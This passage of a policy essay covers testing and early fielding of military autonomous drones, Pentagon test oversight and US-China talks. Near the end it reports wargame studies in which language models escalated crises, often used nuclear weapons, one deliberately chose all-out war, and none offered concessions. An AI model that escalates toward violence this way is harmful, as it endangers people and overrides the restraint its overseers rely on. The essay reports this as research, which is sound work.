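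Modern software is so large that surprises of this kind are hard to avoid. Scharre cites an estimate that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody can tell in advance which would be harmful.

### Why test results go out of date

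The 3/*n* bound applies only to the version of the drone that was tested, in the conditions of the tests. If drones need new software every six to twelve weeks, as in Ukraine, a force would have to fly more than 70 trials a day to complete 3,000 on each version within six weeks, when the next version might arrive. Engineers can save a lot of time by testing only the parts they have changed, but a change in one part may cause a fault in another.

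Test results are also less reliable in new terrain. Anduril, the company that makes the Altius, sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and a person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could ruin a flight plan. A company spokesperson replied that everyone had problems with jamming at that stage. That is probably true, and suggests that testers across the industry had not reproduced the conditions of the war.

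An enemy who adapts is the most serious problem, because the calculation is valid only if situations arise by chance. If a drone makes mistakes in only 1% of situations, an enemy will look for those situations and create them as often as possible. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition software classified pictures that looked like static or wavy lines to people as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. If an enemy found a pattern that made a drone classify an empty roof as a tank, the drone's failure rate would depend mainly on how many roofs the enemy painted with it.

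Testers can partly allow for enemy deception by hiring people to deceive the weapon, which is a more realistic test than flying it against a passive target. But the hired team has only weeks and a limited budget, while a real enemy can keep trying throughout the war and can examine captured drones. A commander should therefore expect the weapon to fail more often in war than it did in tests.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

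Machines that make few errors on average can still make a great many at once. Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones in a day, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object. If the errors are independent, the force makes about ten a day, with a standard deviation of about three, so on most days the number is between 4 and 16. Now suppose the drones' only errors come from a shared flaw, which makes them all attack the wrong objects when the sun is low and the roads are wet. If those conditions occur on 1% of days, the average is still ten errors a day, but the force makes 1,000 errors on each of those days and none on the others.

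| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 100 |
| Days without an error | Almost none | 99 in 100 |
| Errors on the worst day in 100 | About 18 | 1,000 |

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. Scharre argues that software pushes them towards shared failures, because identical systems have identical flaws and a hacker who can get into one can probably get into the rest. He therefore wants armed forces to consider the combined damage that all autonomous weapons of one type operating at the same time could do.

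A shared flaw is also easy to miss in tests. Flying 1,000 identical drones on one sunny afternoon tests them in only one set of conditions. To be reasonably sure of catching a flaw that appears in 1% of situations, testers need about 300 different situations, however many drones fly in each. A fleet with the flaw in the table has a better than even chance of getting through 60 days without an error, so a commander may mistake two months of perfect operation for proof that the drones are safe.

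Force designers can make the worst case less severe without knowing what the flaw is. If half the drones use software from a different supplier, with different flaws, a bad day usually brings 500 errors instead of 1,000, though bad days come about twice as often. A commander can also launch 50 drones, see what they hit, then decide whether to send the rest. This gives up some of the surprise of a massed attack, and it works only if somebody can see the results.

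Something like the shared case happened to the US Navy in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's control software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews worked overnight to tow them ashore, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same report, says that over a dozen boats idled, so the fault may not have affected all 30. Four sailors wrote afterwards that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked at once. The navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

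The boats failed in a fairly safe way, since a stopped boat does less damage than one that speeds up or opens fire. But the drifting boats were still a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and in a battle, a fleet that stopped all at once would be an easy target.

### What other trials have revealed

Drone boats had two accidents off California in the summer of 2025. In the first, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. He was rescued and declined medical attention. A few weeks later, during a navy test in July, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems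 and another company's autonomy software. Tests of each part by itself could easily miss a communication fault like that. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

In November 2025 an Altius drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground after an air force plane released it over Florida. A second one spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. The manufacturer called such incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but it did not say how those flights had gone. Reuters could not establish how many had failed.

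Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. If the two crashes were the only ones in 200 flights, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If there were 20 others, it would be much higher. Press reports of crashes and company reports of flying hours are therefore poor evidence of a drone's reliability. A buyer should insist on the number of attempts and failures for each version of the software.

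### The Pentagon's capacity to check

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic tests of major American weapons, reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year and that the office's redundant work was slowing the fielding of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

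GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorised civilian posts at the office overseeing weapon tests fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 weapon programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, or about three programmes per post before the cuts and a little under four in January. These ratios understate the effect of the cuts because they exclude programmes the office no longer oversees and don't account for differences in staff expertise. Staff told GAO that they were covering fields in which they lacked expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months after work stopped on a support contract.

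Staff also worried that the services might avoid some realistic tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying prototypes and urgently needed weapons. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, according to a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent to Hegseth in August (U.S. Senate, 2026). Both are Democrats who oppose the cuts, but they took these numbers from the GAO's audit.

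The letter also objects that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the removal at the end of August. Keeping a particular weakness secret can be sensible, since an enemy would exploit it, but withdrawing every report leaves voters and most allies with little besides the manufacturers' claims.

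Congress has tried to protect the office. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The Pentagon later asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The standard test methods that the president ordered in his AI memorandum, NSPM-11, could improve matters. They were due on 3 October, through the director of the National Security Agency. Senior officials review them first, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so companies and allies may never see some of them. The White House also wants a plan for computing facilities to include a test range for national-security AI, but only if Congress provides the money. A standard is only as good as the means to verify it, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI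 Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* puts it, and for now those means are shrinking.

The memorandum distinguishes reliability, which means working without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. Three thousand successful trials are strong evidence of reliability but much weaker evidence of robustness, because nobody can list all the conditions that a war will produce.

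### Fielding early and testing first

Supporters of early fielding argue that a weapon improves fastest once its users have it. Anduril says it runs thousands of tests a year and admits that "we do fail … a lot" (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). It redesigned the Ghost after the failures in Ukraine, and says the new model later met performance standards there and in US government tests against jamming. The company also cites the argument that troops gain more from equipment that does 85% of the job now than from a perfect version that comes too late.

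Early use can also provide evidence much faster than a test range. A hundred drones flying three missions a day each complete 3,000 missions in ten days, against real jammers and in real weather. Together with the Pentagon's new policy of counting delay as a risk, this makes a good case for fielding some systems before testing is complete.

However, part of the public argument confuses failure in tests with failure in use. Hart's *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* defends Anduril by arguing that an explosion is better on the test range than on the battlefield. That is right, and it is a reason to test more before fielding. The crashes in Florida do not show that the Altius was a bad idea. They would matter more if troops were already relying on the drone, which Anduril had described as battle-ready.

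Those who want to test machines before use point out that missions work as tests only if someone records the failures, and a mistaken strike far behind the front may go unnoticed. They can add that by the time a fault appears, the force may have thousands of the same machine and no alternative.

The better approach depends mostly on how much damage a failure could do. Early fielding makes sense where one failure does little harm and people can quickly stop or recall the system.

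| System | Harm from one failure | Can people stop it in time? | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply robot away from civilian roads | A lost load | Usually | Field early |
| Small unarmed reconnaissance drone | A crash or a missed enemy | Usually | Field early |
| Interceptor drone over empty ground | A lost interceptor or a friendly drone | Sometimes | Field early in a small area |
| Large uncrewed ship | A collision or a lost ship | Only with a working link | Test first, then sail with an escort |
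| Armed drone that searches for targets without a link | Deaths | No | Test first |
| Target-recommendation software | Many wrong strikes from one error | Only if someone notices | Test first beside a human staff |

A staff can switch off a targeting program within seconds of finding a fault, but it can't bring back missiles already launched at the program's targets. People can overlook this limit because software is easy to update.

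The risk of failure will be hard to measure before use for the navy's planned Modular Attack Surface Craft, an uncrewed vessel that could carry containers, sensors or weapons. Breaking Defense's *Anduril, Hyundai Heavy Industries set sights on US Navy’s unmanned surface vessel* reports that the navy wants one it can field and mass-produce within 18 months of a contract, and that two senior officials are willing to take "calculated risks" to get it right. If the navy had five prototypes for all 18 months, each would have to complete more than one mission a day for the total to reach 3,000. The navy will therefore have to calculate those risks from far fewer trials, and rely more on limits to where the ship can go and what it can fire.

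For many systems, a force can expand use in steps. If it has flown *n* missions without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, so another *n*/3 missions should bring at most one such failure on average. After 300 missions without a serious failure it could fly 100 more, and after those 400 another 133. It would reach 3,000 in about eight steps, though it should set the count back towards the start for a new version or a new kind of terrain. A force that can tolerate ten failures because each one loses only a crate of rations can take far bigger steps. The method gives little protection against a flaw shared by all the machines if every mission takes place in the same conditions.

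GAO has recommended a related change to ordinary weapon programmes. The letter from Warren and Norcross cites GAO's 2025 finding that good practices, such as involving testers early, were largely missing from the Pentagon's policies for its most expensive programmes. Testers who join at the start can check each version as it appears, which takes much less time than a single long test at the end.

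A force can also field a system early without giving it authority to fire. A drone that can search for targets by itself could fly ordinary missions under a pilot while its software records what it would have attacked. Each flight provides a trial in real conditions at no extra danger to bystanders. Analysts would have to examine the cases where the pilot and the software disagreed, since pilots make mistakes too. The method works worst where the force most wants autonomy, because in heavy jamming the pilot can't see what the drone sees, and a one-way drone usually destroys its own recording.

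## Whether rivals' programmes make delay the greater risk

Thorough testing can take months or years, and advocates of speed argue that China and Russia will not wait. The Pentagon's policy of counting delay as an operational risk is based largely on this argument, which assumes that rivals will soon have working autonomous weapons and that the United States would be safer if it fielded its own sooner.

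### What "intelligentised warfare" means

Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three overlapping phases, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Mechanisation gives the forces modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatisation uses networks to improve command and precision strikes, and intelligentisation adds AI. Iida (2022) explains in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* that Chinese authors expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal in intelligentised warfare, with AI and officers each making the decisions they are suited to.

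*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It concludes that the PLA wants AI throughout the kill chain, so that information passes quickly between land, sea and air forces and several machines can work on one task. Many of the articles also discuss logistics.

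At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and very large underwater vehicles. A parade is weak evidence of autonomy because a remotely controlled vehicle can look exactly like an autonomous one. Procurement records are better evidence. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul studied thousands of PLA purchase requests for a March 2026 article in Foreign Affairs. They found prototypes of AI for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support, according to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

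However, prototypes may never reach a unit. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* found that outsiders could not accurately measure how far the PLA had integrated AI, and that PLA researchers saw AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant goal. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that China is trying hard to adopt military AI, but gives little indication of how much of that AI would work in a war.

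### Control from the centre

American critics of automation mostly worry that people will hand decisions to machines. In China, automation may also move decisions from junior officers to senior ones. According to T2COM (2025), a US Army command, a Chinese commander already shares authority with a political officer, who is secretary of the unit's Communist Party committee. If a battalion's sensors and launchers are all connected to software at a distant headquarters, the staff there can choose a target and order the shot themselves. Party leaders who distrust the battalion's officers would find this attractive.

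China's leaders seem to distrust their officers. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six people Xi Jinping appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, are now gone. FPRI (2025), an American research institute, says the PLA uses AI in wargames and war planning to make up for its lack of combat experience.

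CSBA, a defence institute in Washington, describes the decision process the PLA is trying to build as highly centralised and therefore potentially vulnerable. If an enemy cuts the link to headquarters, the machines must wait for orders or act without them, and the officers on the spot will have had little practice making decisions themselves.

PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper, rejects the idea that AI can replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles and found that the number giving a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this point grew only from about 5% to 6%. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and an American officer could give the same reason. But the newspaper prints only what the Commission authorises.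 As Lim says, the counts show an official position and cannot show what officers believe. They also don't show what engineers are building.

Chinese authors also worry about unpredictable machines. Some PLA Daily articles warn that software may fire at secondary targets because of skewed training data, or may score well in evaluations but have little real ability. Wang and colleagues find that many PLA decision-makers have begun to see major challenges in using AI, which may create weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

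Lim also writes that officers who have watched their superiors disappear may exaggerate how ready their units are, a danger the newspaper never mentions. Their reports then become data for the leaders' software. For example, if a missile brigade reports that 90 launchers are ready when only 60 are, and the software plans a strike with all 90, a third of them will be unable to fire.

Lim thinks this affects planning software much more than it does systems that learn from sensors, such as those that recognise targets or track submarines. China could therefore become much better at finding American ships while its command software stays poor. That gives the US Navy a stronger reason to hurry with decoys and missile defences than with drones that choose their own targets.

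### What is known about Russia's V2U drone

Russia's V2U drone is the usual example of a rival having already removed the pilot. CSIS calls it "fully autonomous" and says Russia is already fielding such systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But the same paper says no one has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, although Russia has come closest.

The two statements can both be true if "fully autonomous" means that the V2U can find and attack a target without a pilot. A whole autonomous mission, as CSIS describes it, also requires the drone to plan its own route, navigate without satellites and choose how to strike. But CSIS gives no number of flights or hit rate, and does not explain how anyone established what the V2U does by itself. Its description is an unverified claim by informed analysts.

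Verifying that a drone chose its own target would be hard. A strike under heavy jamming does not prove it, because the crew could have entered the coordinates before launch.

Russia is behind in another part of automation. Russian military theorists have called Delta, Ukraine's software, a clear advantage for Ukraine, and CSIS reports that Moscow is urgently building an equivalent called Svod. To keep up with the leader in this area, an American planner would therefore have to copy Ukraine, where people still choose most targets.

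### When being faster helps

Even if a rival's weapon works, building the same weapon may be a poor response to it. If Russia fielded thousands of drones that hunt trucks without a pilot, Ukraine would need interceptors, nets and decoys to protect its trucks. A Ukrainian drone that hunts Russian trucks might be worth having, but it would do little to stop the Russian drones. Rivals' programmes are therefore a better reason to field defences quickly than to copy the weapons, and US policy already exempts many such defences from senior review.

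Faster decisions also help only if deciding takes up much of the time. Suppose an army takes an hour to hit a target: five minutes to identify it, five to approve the strike, 20 to wait for a free launcher and 30 for the drone to fly there. Removing human approval would cut the hour by 8%, whereas buying more launchers and placing them closer to the front could cut it by much more. But if a missile will hit a ship in 60 seconds, a 20-second approval takes a third of the time left, and removing it may save the ship.

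### The choice between fielding early and testing longer

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind and both may end up worse off. A simple game shows when this happens with autonomous weapons. Each of two states can field a weapon early or test it longer. Suppose a state gains 4 if it alone fields early and loses 10 if it alone lacks the weapon. A state that fields early also loses 6 through faults in its own weapons, and its rival loses 2, for example when a faulty drone hits the rival's ship. The numbers are invented. The table gives State A's result first and State B's second.

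| | B tests longer | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 0, 0 | −12, −2 |
| **A fields early** | −2, −12 | −8, −8 |

If A expects B to test, A does better by testing too (0 rather than −2). If A expects B to field early, A does better by fielding early (−8 rather than −12). Both would prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will. A should test longer if the chance that B fields early is below this threshold:

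(cost of own faults − value of a lead) ÷ (cost of falling behind − value of a lead)

With these numbers, the threshold is 2 ÷ 6, or one in three.

If the harm a state suffers from its own faults is more than 10, it should test longer whatever its rival does. If the harm is less than 4, it should field early whatever its rival does, but both states can end up worse off as a result. For example, if the harm is 3, both field early and each loses 5, although each would have lost nothing if both had tested longer. The harm a state suffers from its rival's faults does not affect these thresholds, because the state cannot prevent it by testing its own weapons. Neither state has a reason to count the harm its own faults do to the other.

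These conditions apply to each kind of weapon separately. Fielding missile defences early usually makes sense, because a navy without them could lose its ships. An armed drone boat for peacetime patrols is a good candidate for delay, since a navy can manage without it for another year and a mistaken shot could start a war.

A state can also make restraint safer by preparing to catch up. If it keeps a tested design and a factory ready, it might be behind for months instead of years, reducing the loss from 10 to 7. The threshold then rises to two in three. But a rival may see the factory and conclude that fielding has begun.

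States act on their beliefs about a rival, and those beliefs may be wrong. A 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war from RAND, an American research institute, warned that the perceived potential of AI capabilities affects deterrence "whether they exist or not". In the example, if a parade raises A's estimate of the chance that B will field early from 20% to 40%, A will stop testing and field its own weapon, even if the vehicles in the parade were empty shells. An American official who exaggerates the V2U to win money for drones could have the same effect on Washington, as could boasts about American speed on Beijing.

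Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that competition can also make an institution less willing to evaluate systems thoroughly. This makes it harder to judge reliably whether delay is the greater risk, because an armed force that tests less will probably have more faults in its systems and know less about the harm they could cause.

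### A crisis between fast-moving forces

In a wargame RAND published in 2020, players acted out a crisis between forces equipped with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert.

Giving a machine more freedom to fire signals commitment because it makes holding back harder, which is also why the signal is dangerous. RAND says machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, particularly attempts to calm a crisis. It also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. RAND describes the report as exploratory, and a single wargame can show that something could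 happen but not how often it would.

Suppose two groups of armed drone boats meet, and each has orders to stay one alert level above the other. If five steps separate an ordinary patrol from firing and each step takes 20 seconds, one side opens fire after 100 seconds, even though neither government ordered its boats to start a fight. A duty officer might need ten minutes to reach a minister. Requiring a person's permission to go beyond the fourth step would prevent the fight.

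Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. Payne summarises two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China crisis. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, each side announced an intention, which could be false, and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side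 whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

The models often used nuclear weapons. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides when it played against a copy of itself. The table shows how many of those times it reached each step or went further. It also shows how often GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in scenarios with and without a deadline.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
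|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, no deadline | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, deadline | 8 of 8 | 2 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. Those choices were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

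These results are weak evidence about how real states would behave. The models had no citizens to lose, and no human leaders played the same games for comparison. Some scenarios encouraged boldness by telling a leader that the opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios.

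The experiment is more useful as a warning about software that advises military staff. GPT-5.2 looked cautious until the scenario had a deadline, so a ministry that tested it only in open-ended crises would have misjudged it. Payne recommends testing models with different time limits, which takes few resources and requires no knowledge of Chinese or Russian programmes.

### Measures that need little trust

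Rivals can reduce some of these dangers without inspecting each other's weapons. The clearest case is keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, since each government has its own reasons to prevent a faulty program from starting a nuclear war. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The White House's account at the time mentioned only human control over the decision to use the weapons, which would still allow AI to sort the warning data a president relies on.

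Automation is still tempting. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz showing that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. That might appeal to a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders. But the government would be accepting a permanent risk of accidental war to make its threat more convincing, which is a very bad trade when submarines can already retaliate after a first strike.

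Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI more generally in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

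The agreement does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work. As Bessent worded it, the agreement also requires very little. A general who orders an invasion and then releases 10,000 drones to find their own targets would comply, because a human was involved in launching the major operation.

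A channel for reporting incidents is more practical. The Los Angeles Times reports that the two governments first tried to discuss one in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the talks to export controls. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel and a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the Shenzhen summit, the plan was to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

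The channel still needs rules and staff. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree when to notify each other. He and other experts gave mainly civilian examples, such as an AI agent breaking into a website or a cyberattack shutting down a hospital. The governments should also use the channel for accidents involving armed drones, because in a real crisis, unlike in Payne's games, the side that had the accident could call and explain.

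A call helps only if the other side answers, and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Permanently staffing the channel with technical officers could make it easier to use, because a minister would not have to decide whether to answer.

Rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles would help even when neither side calls the other. In 2014 the American, Chinese and other navies agreed a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, written with crewed ships in mind. Under the code, ships should avoid actions such as pointing guns or fire-control radars at each other. An addition for armed drone boats could require them to broadcast that they are uncrewed, keep a minimum distance, and turn away if they lose contact with their operators.

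Keeping boats farther apart gives their operators more time to act. Two boats approaching each other at 30 knots each will meet in about 65 seconds if they start two kilometres apart, but in more than five minutes if they start ten kilometres apart. An operator can use the extra time to check what the other boat is and order a turn. Each navy could check with its own radar whether the other's boats kept their distance, without knowing anything about their software.
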